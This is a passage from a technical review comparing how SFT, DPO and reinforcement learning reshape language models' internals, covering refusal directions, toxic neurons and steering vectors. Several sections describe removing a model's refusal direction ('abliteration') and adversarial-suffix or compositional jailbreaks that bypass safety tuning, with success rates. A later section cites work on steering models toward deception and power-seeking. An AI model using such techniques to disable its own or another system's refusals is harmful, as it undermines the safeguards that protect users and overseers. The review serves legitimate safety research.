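The researchers then examined the eight attention heads (separate units within the attention layers) that contribute most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contribution fell sharply. So the direction weakens when a user tricks this model into complying, without anyone editing its activations. This makes it less likely that the direction is just a convenient place to interfere with the model, although the experiment covers only one model and one suffix.

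### An SFT-only model that keeps refusing

Comparing models with the same base removes differences in pretraining. Du and colleagues did this with three 8-billion-parameter models: the Llama 3.1 base model, the SFT checkpoint of Tülu 3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. They computed a direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then tested it on 100 prompts of each kind. They also applied the base model's direction to both tuned models, and the SFT model's direction to Instruct. The table shows the share of outputs that opened with a stock refusal phrase.

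| Prompts and intervention | Source of the direction | Base | Tülu 3 SFT | Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, direction ablated | no intervention | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| | base | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| | SFT | – | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| | Instruct | – | – | 0.01 |
| Harmless, direction added | no intervention | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| | base | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| | SFT | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
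| | Instruct | – | – | 1.00 |

The SFT model's own direction is enough to produce refusal, since adding it raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 100%. But refusal doesn't depend on it much, since ablating it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 99% to 79%. The same procedure lowered Instruct's refusals from 98% to 1%. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the 79% figure is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap between the models.

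The SFT model's direction is also unlikely to have been poorly estimated. When Du and colleagues ablated it from Instruct, refusals fell from 98% to 36%, about two-thirds of the drop caused by ablating Instruct's own direction. The SFT direction therefore controls much of the refusal in another developer's finished model, even though most of the SFT model's own refusals survive without it. The SFT model presumably has other ways of refusing. Some of the 79% may also reflect scoring errors, because Du and colleagues identified refusals only by matching phrases, and their list includes "I don't" and "I am not", which can also begin an answer that goes on to comply.

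Labunets found a similar pattern in the released OLMo 2 checkpoints. A working refusal direction was present after SFT, but ablating it reduced refusals much less than ablation did at the later checkpoints, after DPO and RLVR. The SFT direction was closely aligned with the finished model's direction. The direction seems to have been in place after SFT, and refusal seems to have come to depend on it more afterwards. Labunets cautions that the checkpoints also differ in their data and training history, so the comparison doesn't show that any one stage caused the change. The Allen Institute for AI made both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, and similar SFT data could have produced the same pattern in both.

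SFT alone can't explain why Tülu 3's SFT model keeps refusing after ablation, because ablation worked well on the Qwen and Yi models that Arditi and colleagues labelled as fine-tuned. The wording of the refusals in the training data is a more promising explanation. Labunets found that training on refusals with varied openings can weaken the effect of ablation. Qwen and Yi are consistent with this, since Arditi and colleagues needed only two stock openings to recognise refusals in Qwen and one in Yi. If Tülu 3's SFT data contain more varied refusals, that could explain the difference, but this is a guess.

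### What the Llama comparison leaves open

The models in the SFT and Instruct columns come from different pipelines. The SFT checkpoint is an early stage of Tülu 3, while Meta tuned Instruct with its own data. The models differ in their SFT examples, refusal wording and chat templates, as well as in whether they had preference training. Any of these could contribute to the difference between 79% and 1%.

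Instruct's preference training was also DPO, not RLHF. None of the three models had any reinforcement learning, so the table can't show what reinforcement learning adds. It does show that a model trained without reinforcement learning can depend almost entirely on a single refusal direction.

Du and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Instruct's internal tendency to refuse. Their evidence is that adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests but Instruct only 8%. The differences between the two pipelines weaken this argument too. Oddly, the 85% is higher than the 59% that the same direction produced in the base model it came from. The table has no control with a random direction of the same length, so the SFT model may refuse whenever something disturbs its activations. A fairer test of the tuning methods would start from one base model and match the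 settings, as *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) does for SFT and ORPO.

Ablating the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on either tuned model, and its cosine similarity to both of their directions was very low. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions generally transfer poorly from base to tuned models, and they cite further tests on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Their conclusion fits Llama and Gemma better than Qwen. In Gemma, ablating the base direction from the chat model lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen, the same ablation lowered them from 85% to 13%, not far from the 4% that remained after ablating the chat model's own direction. Steering with Qwen's base direction was less successful and made the model refuse 27% of harmless requests, compared with 68% for the chat direction.

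### Truthfulness barely changes

Low similarity between refusal directions could mean that tuning rearranged the whole activation space, which would tell us little about refusal. Du and colleagues' work on truthfulness provides a check on this possibility. They computed a difference-in-means direction for truthfulness in each of the same three Llama models, and the three directions were highly similar.

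They then used each direction as a probe, always testing it on a dataset left out when computing that direction. The six datasets contained statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary, inventors, animals, chemical elements and general facts. On the SFT model's activations, the base model's probe scored between 0.4 percentage points below and 2.2 points above the SFT model's own probe. On Instruct's activations, the difference ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above. On the city statements, for example, the base probe classified 95.9% of Instruct's activations correctly, compared with 94.7% for Instruct's own probe.

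The base direction also worked for steering. Du and colleagues asked the models to label statements as "TRUE" or "FALSE" and tried to flip the answer by adding or subtracting the direction. For false statements, they measured the effect as:

$$\text{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P} - P}{1 - P}$$

$P$ is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" before steering, and $\tilde P$ is the same difference afterwards. Since the difference can't exceed 1, the formula gives the shift from steering as a share of the largest possible shift. For example, if the difference moved from −0.8 to 0.7, the effect would be 1.5/1.8, or 0.83. Steering the SFT model with its own direction gave effects between 0.64 and 0.91 across the six datasets, and the base direction gave effects within 0.02 of these. In the Instruct model, the effects of its own direction and the base direction differed by at most 0.04. The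 base and Instruct versions of Mistral 7B gave similar results. Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral SFT model because it did no better than guessing on these statements.

Other features of the Llama models also changed little. Du and colleagues used activation patching to map where the models store facts, and on each of seven datasets both tuned models' maps correlated with the base model's at about 0.98 or more. They also identified ten neurons as regulating confidence in the base model. All ten were on the SFT model's list of such neurons, and eight were on Instruct's.

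Tuning therefore didn't change everything, so the change in the refusal direction needs a more specific explanation. Perhaps tuning had much more to add for refusal, because the base model already distinguished true statements from false ones but refused only 21% of harmful requests.

The prompts could also have contributed. Du and colleagues computed the truthfulness directions from bare statements, but for refusal they used each tuned model's official chat template and a plain user-and-assistant format for the base model. The best refusal direction also came from a different token position in each Llama model: the fourth from last in the base model, the second from last in the SFT model and the last in Instruct. Some of the low similarity between refusal directions may reflect these different tokens rather than a different way of refusing.

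### Safety data in pretraining

Two SFT-only models can also differ because of what they learned before tuning. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, trained versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of web text. They scored the text for harm from 0 (safest) to 5 and made four kinds of change:

- they kept only the text with a score of 0
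- they added text with scores of 1 to 3 after another model had rewritten it with educational context
- they turned text with scores of 4 and 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why
- they inserted a warning tag at random points in harmful text, amounting to 5% of its length

Maini and colleagues then tuned every version on ordinary dialogues and safety examples. They describe no preference or reinforcement learning stage, so these are SFT-only chat models that differ mainly in their pretraining data. After tuning, each model complied with almost no harmful requests on standard safety benchmarks.

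Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether refusal in six of these versions depended on one direction. ("Abliteration" is a popular name for removing a refusal direction.) They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, both with the direction intact and with it removed, and had GPT-5 judge whether each answer was a refusal. On a small subset of prompts, GPT-5's judgements had a correlation of about 0.98 with human annotators'.

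The versions pretrained on unfiltered text or only on the safest text refused less often when the researchers removed the direction. The version with rewritten text refused the most harmful requests beforehand, but answered many of them afterwards. Adding warning tags to the rewritten text made refusal much less dependent on the direction, and adding refusal dialogues also helped. The version that combined all of these changed least. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout.

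Agnihotri and colleagues infer that combining different kinds of safety data spreads the refusal signal more widely through the model's activations. They also conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, but none of the six versions was trained that way. The versions trained on refusal dialogues were also trained on filtered and rewritten text, and they held up relatively well.

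Their method of finding the direction raises a more serious doubt. They describe subtracting the mean harmful activation from the harmful examples and the mean harmless activation from the harmless ones, then pooling the results and using principal component analysis to find the direction along which the data vary most. But a refusal direction is defined by the difference between the two means, which the subtraction removes.

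The invented model with two-number activations shows how subtracting each group's mean can hide the refusal direction. The harmful activations, (4, 7) and (6, 5), have mean (5, 6), so they become (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The harmless activations, (1, 3) and (3, 1), have mean (2, 2) and become the same two points. The pooled data now vary only along (1, −1), which is almost at a right angle to the refusal direction (3, 4), with a cosine of −0.14. The new harmful request (5, 5) has no component along (1, −1), so removing that direction changes nothing and the model still refuses.

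In a real model, the direction of greatest variation may overlap with the refusal direction. If the code matches the published description, the two probably overlapped in several of these models, since removing the direction of greatest variation reduced their refusals. But when a model keeps refusing, we can't tell whether its refusal is spread over many directions or the method missed the important one. Qwen3 14B, which Agnihotri and colleagues included for comparison, lost none of its refusals, even though they note that earlier work had found Qwen 2.5 highly susceptible. Repeating the test with difference-in-means directions would help distinguish the two explanations.

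The comparison between versions has other weaknesses. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the study reports no error bars. SFT also differed slightly between versions, since Maini and colleagues added tagged examples to the tuning data of the models that had seen tags in pretraining. The repository name of the version with all the ingredients suggests that it used a later mix of tuning data than the other five. The warning tags may well make refusal less dependent on one direction, but some of their effect could come from tuning.

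Probe results also suggest that safety data in pretraining affect how a model represents harm. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same 1.7-billion-parameter design and introduced the safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. They trained linear probes on the final layer to tell safe web text from harmful. The probes did this better when the safety data came in earlier. The effect was slight without warning tags and clearer with them, and it persisted after instruction tuning. Models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so timing may not be the only cause.

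Better separation didn't make the models safer under ordinary sampling. The probes separated harmful text most cleanly in the model that Sam and colleagues gave safety data from the start, but the models that got the data from the 20% or 60% mark often complied with fewer harmful requests in that setting.

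## What does DPO change inside a model?

DPO changes a model's weights very little, but in several experiments the small changes added up to a shift in activations that one or a few directions could largely describe. Much of this evidence concerns toxic language rather than refusal. However, the researchers ran DPO themselves, so they could compare a model just before and after it, which is rarely possible with released chat models.

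### Toxic vectors survive DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave an early account in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They applied DPO directly to the pretrained models GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B to stop them from continuing text in a toxic way.

Their explanation centres on the MLP blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines when it activates, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream:

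$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i\, v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The function $f$ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero.

To find the neurons that promote toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and it reached 94% accuracy. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Many of the words these vectors promote were swear words and insults. Subtracting one of the vectors from GPT-2's last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text.

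The DPO training data consisted of 24,576 pairs of continuations. GPT-2 generated the preferred ones normally and the rejected ones while the probe steered it towards toxicity. Training lowered GPT-2's toxicity score to 0.208, but every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO. The toxic value vectors barely changed, but their neurons activated less.

In GPT-2, this happened because the residual stream had shifted before it reached the toxic neurons, which lowered its dot product with their keys. The shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still produced it because GPT-2's inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of the value vectors they multiply.

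Suppose 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and DPO moves each of their value vectors by −0.01 along the same direction. Each neuron then adds an extra 0.001 along that direction, so together they shift the residual stream by 1, even though each value vector changed only slightly.

Llama 2 didn't show this pattern, so DPO produced different mechanisms in the two architectures. Each MLP neuron in Llama 2 has a gate, an extra factor that can switch the neuron off. After DPO, both the gate and the other factor were lower for the toxic neurons.

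Lee and colleagues then tried to undo the training. In GPT-2, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by 10, and toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, close to its level before DPO. In Llama 2, forcing eight gates open raised toxicity from 0.138 to 0.217, only about a third of the way back to the original 0.359. They suspect that the KL penalty implicit in DPO's loss keeps the changes small and spread out.

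### Toxic neurons explain little of the effect

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested whether quietening toxic neurons without DPO has nearly the same effect as DPO, as it should if DPO works mainly by quietening them. The researchers trained GPT-2 medium and three newer models with DPO on toxicity pairs made in the same way. Then, in each original model, they set only the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

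The table shows the toxicity scores. They aren't comparable with Lee and colleagues' scores because a different classifier produced them.

| Intervention | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Patch 256 toxic neurons | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Patch every neuron that moved away from toxicity | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
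| Subtract the probe direction at the last layer | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Adjust 55% of neurons by 1% each | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The rest of the effect came from neurons throughout the MLP blocks. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the others contributed more, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in Llama and Gemma and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral, probably because it left out the neurons that contributed more. The four groups together make up more than half of all MLP neurons, so this result confirms that the effect is diffuse but doesn't narrow down where it comes from.

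This result is compatible with the earlier reversal experiment, because turning up seven neurons can make GPT-2 toxic again even if DPO achieved most of its reduction in toxicity through other neurons.

Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on which way each neuron's value vector pointed relative to the probe. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity scores in all four models, though it reduced text quality slightly more. Subtracting the probe direction at the last layer, which is even simpler, achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. So a change can involve most of a model's neurons and still lie largely along one direction in the residual stream, because thousands of neurons can each add a little in that direction.

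Toxicity may not be a single direction. Yang and colleagues tested three directions in GPT-2 and found that the same neuron could reduce toxicity along one and increase it along another.

### SFT, DPO and unlearning from the same starting point

A comparison closer to refusal comes from Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which every input combines a task with some text. Neither part is unsafe alone, just as "design" is fine with "cycle" but not with "bomb". After teaching a model to follow instructions, they tuned copies of it for safety in three ways:

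- SFT on the preferred responses
- DPO on preferred and rejected responses
- unlearning, which adds a penalty to the SFT loss for giving the rejected response a high probability

The preferred response to every unsafe input was a repeated "null" token, which stood in for a refusal.

They then subtracted the weights before safety tuning, $W$, from the weights after it to get the change, $\Delta W$. For the first matrix of a late MLP block, the outputs of $\Delta W$ lay mostly in the null space of $W^\top$, the set of output directions that $W$ can't produce. $\Delta W$ also responded much more strongly to unsafe inputs than to safe ones. The null-space result held in all three cases.

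A small example shows what this achieves. Let the first number in an activation represent the task, and let the second be above zero only for unsafe combinations:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Before safety tuning, the safe input (3, 0) and the unsafe input (3, 2) both give (3, 0), so later layers can't respond to them differently. With $\Delta W$ added, the safe input still gives (3, 0) but the unsafe one gives (3, 2), so later layers can use the second number to trigger a refusal.

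Even a random change to this matrix would lie mostly in the null space, so the overlap alone is limited evidence. In minGPT, the architecture used here, the matrix has four times as many outputs as inputs, which leaves at least three quarters of the output directions out of its reach. Better evidence is that further instruction tuning without safety data produced a change that overlapped with the null space much less.

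Jain and colleagues measured how far this separated the two kinds of input. With $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ for the mean activations on unsafe and safe inputs, they computed for each activation $a$:

$$\tau = \|a - \mu_U\| - \|a - \mu_S\|$$

A negative value means the input is closer to the unsafe mean. In the invented model with two-number activations, the harmful request at (5, 5) is 1 unit from the harmful mean (5, 6) and 4.24 units from the harmless mean (2, 2), so $\tau$ is −3.24. After safety tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, especially in deeper layers, and the gap between them was wider after DPO and unlearning than after SFT.

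The unsafe cluster also stretched along one direction, which accounted for about 62% of its total spread (measured by singular values), compared with 12% for the largest direction in the safe cluster. This resembles a refusal direction, but the training data could have produced it, since the correct answer to every unsafe input was the same token. Labunets found that varied refusal wording weakens the effect of ablation, which is a reason to expect a single direction to be less dominant with real refusals.

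All three methods taught the models to give the null response to at least 99.6% of ordinary unsafe inputs. The methods differed more under attack, and the next table shows how often a jailbreak succeeded when it combined a safe task with an unsafe one.

| Method | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.1% | 92.5% |
| DPO | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Unlearning | 27.1% | 51.2% |

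DPO was much more robust than SFT at both learning rates, although the learning rate also mattered considerably. Two other kinds of jailbreak succeeded more than 92% of the time against every method. One mixed safe and unsafe text, and the other used task tokens that were missing from the safety data. Successful jailbreaks produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that $\Delta W$ barely affected them. Arditi and colleagues found much the same with their adversarial suffix.

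DPO may outperform SFT partly because SFT changes the weights in a useful direction but not far enough. When Jain and colleagues moved the SFT model's weights further along its own $\Delta W$, the model became substantially more robust and still performed well on safe inputs. The methods also used different data, since only DPO and unlearning trained on the rejected responses, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss function from that of the data.

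The researchers found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. But for these models they compared the base version with the finished chat version, so any stage of the pipeline could have created the clusters.

### Patching a tuned model into its base

If preference tuning acts mainly in certain layers, copying those layers' activations into the base model should make it behave more like the tuned one. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, tried this with Llama 3.2 1B and its Instruct version, on 80 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The outcome was the change in

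$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Copying activations from Instruct raised this gap, most of all in the middle layers. Copying random noise or the base model's own activations had almost no effect.

Chaudhury concludes that alignment is concentrated around layer 8 of 16, but the evidence for a single layer is thin. It comes from a LASSO regression that predicted the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. LASSO sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, and only layer 8's stayed non-zero. However, LASSO often keeps just one of several closely related predictors, and neighbouring layers have very similar activations. The coefficient is also negative (−0.18), so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain from patching.

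The reverse experiment is also evidence against Instruct's preferences having a single location. When Chaudhury copied base activations into Instruct, little changed. If the preferences depended on one middle layer, replacing that layer's activations should have weakened them. Perhaps Instruct's later layers can restore what the patch removes.

The claim that the change has low rank, meaning that it uses only a few independent directions, rests on another patching experiment. At layer 9, Chaudhury reduced Instruct's activations to their four largest components, and patching these had nearly the same effect as patching the full activations (161.6 against 160.3). The text puts the four components' share of the variance at about 15%, but the results table gives a ratio of 0.986. If the components preserve nearly all of the activations, this result is unsurprising and is only weak evidence about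 alignment.

The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of DPO, because comparing the base model with Instruct measures the combined effect of all of Instruct's post-training. Chaudhury is also inconsistent about how Instruct was trained, describing it as supervised fine-tuned in the text but labeling it DPO in a figure.

### The claim that DPO is a steering vector

A stronger version of the low-rank claim comes from Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*. They argue that DPO does little more than add one fixed vector to a model's activations. Their derivation starts from the last step of a language model, where the log-probability of a token $y$ depends on the dot product of the final activation $h$ with that token's output vector $e_y$:

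$$\log \pi(y) = h\cdot e_y - \log\sum_{y'} e^{\,h\cdot e_{y'}}$$

For a preferred token $w$ and a rejected token $l$, the sum cancels:

$$\log\pi(w) - \log\pi(l) = h\cdot(e_w - e_l)$$

DPO increases this difference, so its gradient pushes $h$ along $e_w - e_l$.

The algebra is correct for a single token, but it doesn't establish a fixed steering vector. Whole responses diverge after their first different token, and from then on the two have different activations. The vector $e_w - e_l$ also varies from one pair of tokens to the next. And SFT has a similar gradient. For a target token $y$, it pushes $h$ along

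$$e_y - \sum_{y'}\pi(y')\,e_{y'}$$

which is the target's output vector minus the average output vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. If the form of its gradient makes DPO mere steering, then SFT is mere steering too.

The case for one shared vector therefore depends on the experiments. Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on two public preference datasets. For each test prompt, they subtracted the base model's final-layer activation from the DPO model's, then averaged these shifts to get a vector $v^\star$. Most of the individual shifts had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.96 with $v^\star$. The matrix of shifts typically had a second singular value less than a tenth of its first, so one direction accounted for most of the change. Subtracting $v^\star$ from the DPO model's activations nearly restored the base model's behaviour.

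That last result adds less than it seems to. If $d$ is the shift for one prompt, the DPO activation is $h_0 + d$, where $h_0$ is the base activation. Subtracting the average shift gives

$$h_0 + d - v^\star$$

Since $d$ is close to $v^\star$, this is close to $h_0$. At the final layer, little computation remains to change the answer, so the model should behave much like its base version. The experiment mostly confirms that the shifts are similar.

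Part of each shift may also be specific to the prompt. When a shift has a cosine of 0.94 with $v^\star$, its component perpendicular to $v^\star$ is about a third as long as the whole shift. That component could include whatever distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless one, while $v^\star$ reflects a general change in conversational style.

Raina and colleagues cite results from Jain and colleagues in support, but the two studies describe different patterns. Safety tuning barely affected safe inputs in Jain and colleagues' models, whereas a fixed vector would move every input equally. The training data may explain the difference, because general conversational preferences also apply to harmless prompts.

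Other work supports the weaker claim that preferences need only a few directions. *PALC* describes a small network that adjusts a language model's output to match human preferences without retraining the model. In the paper's experiments, preferences occupied a surprisingly low-dimensional space. But the network's adjustments vary with position in the text, so they aren't a single fixed vector.

### Where in the model the change appears

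In *D-STEER*, Raina and colleagues found that one direction dominated most clearly in layers 22 to 30 of the models they studied. Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *SPINAL*, report a similar range, typically layers 21 to 30, across several model families. They score each layer on how strongly its activations contract into fewer directions and on how far the distribution over tokens moves between neighbouring layers. In DPO-tuned models, contraction rose sharply in the last layers and movement fell smoothly. The two papers have three authors in common (Vinija Jain, Aman Chadha and Amitava Das), so their agreement is not an independent replication.

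*MENTIS* (2026) compares instruction-tuned models with their preference-tuned versions using a geometric measure it calls torsion. The change was largest at different layers in different architectures. In Tülu 3 8B, it was largest at layers 29 and 30, near the end of the model.

These profiles show where two models differ most, which may not be where training changed the weights or where refusal is determined. A difference that starts in an early layer can persist, and even grow, through to the last one. Yang and colleagues also found the largest reductions in toxicity in later layers, but warn that this may partly reflect their use of a probe from the final layer. The causal experiments point to earlier layers. Chaudhury's strongest patches were in the middle of the model, and none of Arditi and colleagues' refusal directions came from the last fifth of the layers.

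### Does a low-rank change mean that alignment is simulated?

The rank of the change DPO makes describes how the tuned model differs from its base, but the tuned model's behaviour also depends on what the base model could already do. Rank therefore doesn't establish Raina and colleagues' conclusion that DPO teaches models "to Behave, not to Believe" and that alignment is "simulated".

Suppose a model refuses when some number in its activations exceeds 4. In the base model, this number is 3 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones, so the model never refuses. If tuning adds 2 to the number for every request, it becomes 5 for harmful requests and 3 for harmless ones, and the model refuses only the harmful ones. Tuning only adds one fixed vector to the activations, but the refusals are selective because the model learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones in pretraining.

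If aligned behaviour is only simulated because one steering vector can produce it, then the same is true of bad behaviour, yet few people would conclude that a model's deception is harmless for that reason. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), hallucination, deception and power-seeking were among the easiest traits to increase with a steering vector. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies how models become misaligned using low-rank vectors built from the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one, much as Raina and colleagues do.

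*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the individual activation differences have high cosine similarity with their average. This similarity measures how well one vector approximates a change in behaviour, not whether the model holds a value or how consistently it would act on one.

There is better evidence that DPO can be shallow in a narrower sense, in that it can leave the unwanted ability in the model along with ways to reach it. Lee and colleagues restored GPT-2's toxicity by changing seven neurons, and some of Jain and colleagues' jailbreaks nearly always worked. But a model needs some representation of toxic language to recognise and avoid it, so the survival of the toxic vectors isn't a sign of pretence.

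Du and colleagues found that truthfulness directions hardly change between base and tuned models. This gives little support to the idea that beliefs stay the same, because those directions concern plain facts, which we wouldn't expect preference tuning to change.

These results also don't show that DPO is shallower than SFT. That would require the same measurements on an SFT model trained from the same base. In the only direct comparison here, Jain and colleagues' DPO models resisted one kind of jailbreak much better than their SFT models did. Raina and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's values stay consistent when prompts are paraphrased or describe counterfactual situations. Running such tests on models that share a base and ordinarily behave similarly, but whose changes differ in rank, would show whether low-rank changes generalise worse.

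## What does reinforcement learning change that SFT and DPO do not?

Online reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written. In maths models, it strengthens and diversifies internal signals more consistently than DPO does. This may be due to training on the model's own samples rather than to the reward, because SFT on such samples has some of the same effects. The evidence about refusal is only indirect, because no study comparing these methods included reinforcement learning with a safety reward or measured whether the models refused.

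### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

In theory, DPO and RLHF should produce the same model. To see why, write $\delta_\pi$ for how strongly a model $\pi$ favours the preferred response over the rejected one:

$$\delta_\pi = \log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

Let $\Delta r$ be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. From Rafailov and colleagues' formula for the best solution to the RLHF objective, $\pi^*$, it follows that

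$$\beta\,\big(\delta_{\pi^*} - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) = \Delta r$$

RLHF therefore starts from the reference model's preference and adds the difference in reward, divided by $\beta$. DPO trains the model so that $\sigma(\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}))$ predicts how often people choose $y_w$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the true frequency is $\sigma(\Delta r)$, so the prediction is correct when $\beta(\delta_{\pi_\theta} - \delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}})$ equals $\Delta r$, which is the RLHF equation rearranged. If this holds for every pair of responses, each response has the same probability under DPO as under RLHF.

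The argument assumes that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model describes, that the data reveal their true preference frequencies for all responses, and that training finds the optimum. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that it also needs the RLHF optimum to favour the responses people prefer. This requires, for every pair,

$$\Delta r > -\beta\,\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

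Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the preferred response has a reward 0.2 higher than the rejected one, so RLHF adds 2 to $\delta$. If the reference model makes the preferred response about 20 times less likely than the rejected one, its $\delta$ is −3 and the RLHF optimum is −1. At that optimum, the model is still 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one. A DPO model that moves from −3 to −1 also still favours the rejected response, even though its loss on this pair falls from 0.693 to 0.598.

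Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize different objectives in such cases. However, the equation for the optimum holds whether $\delta_{\pi^*}$ is positive or negative, and with accurate preference frequencies DPO would also settle at −1. Their condition seems to identify when the shared optimum is bad, rather than when the two optima differ.

The methods can differ when data are limited. If people judge each pair only once, DPO can keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two responses without limit. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made even preferred responses extremely unlikely. They also cite evidence that the reward implicit in a DPO model generalises worse to new kinds of data than a separate reward model does.

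### Why equal outputs need not mean equal internals

Even if two training methods reached the same optimum, their models would have to match only in the probability they give each response, and many different sets of weights can produce the same probabilities. Suppose one model refuses when a number in its activations exceeds 4. Another could store half of that number in each of two places and add the halves in a later layer. The two models would answer every request identically, but setting one stored value to zero would disable refusal in the first model and only halve the signal in the second.

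Models with equal scores can still differ in their outputs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) shows this with a small network trained to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit, so many different sets of answers earn a perfect score. The researchers tuned the network either with SFT on one arbitrary choice of correct labels or with reinforcement learning that rewarded any correct label. Both could reach high accuracy, but reinforcement learning stayed closer to the original network's output probabilities. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the network already gives with some probability, whereas SFT pulls the network towards whatever labels the data contain.

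### Stronger and more varied pathways in maths models

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares the internals of four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consists of an SFT model and the same model after further tuning. The further tuning used PPO in one pair, DPO in another, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in the other two. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares each sampled answer with other answers to the same question.

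The researchers treated each model as a network of pathways, each running from the output $O$ of one attention or MLP block to the input $H$ of a later one. They estimated how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if they removed a pathway:

$$W \approx -\langle \nabla_H \mathcal{L},\, O\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla_H \mathcal{L}$ describes how the loss responds to small changes in $H$, so the formula avoids having to remove the pathways one at a time. The loss here measures how unlikely a model finds its own answer. The researchers kept only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly and at similar length, then summarised the pathway weights in three ways:

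- Activation intensity is the average of $|W|$ over all pathways and questions.
- Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of $|W|$, $-\sum_b p_b \log p_b$, where $p_b$ is the share of values in bin $b$. It is higher when the values spread over more bins.
- Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme weights dominate. It is the average of $(W-\mu)^4$ divided by the squared variance, minus 3, where $\mu$ is the mean weight.

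For example, if one pathway out of 100 has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, kurtosis is about 95. If half have weight 1 and half have weight 0, it is −2.

The tests used three sets of maths problems: GSM8K, MATH and College Math. For each set, the researchers measured the opening of the answers at up to four lengths. The table gives the changes on MATH for openings 10% as long as the average answer.

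| Starting model | Further tuning | Activation intensity | Information complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | +19% | +44% | −38% |
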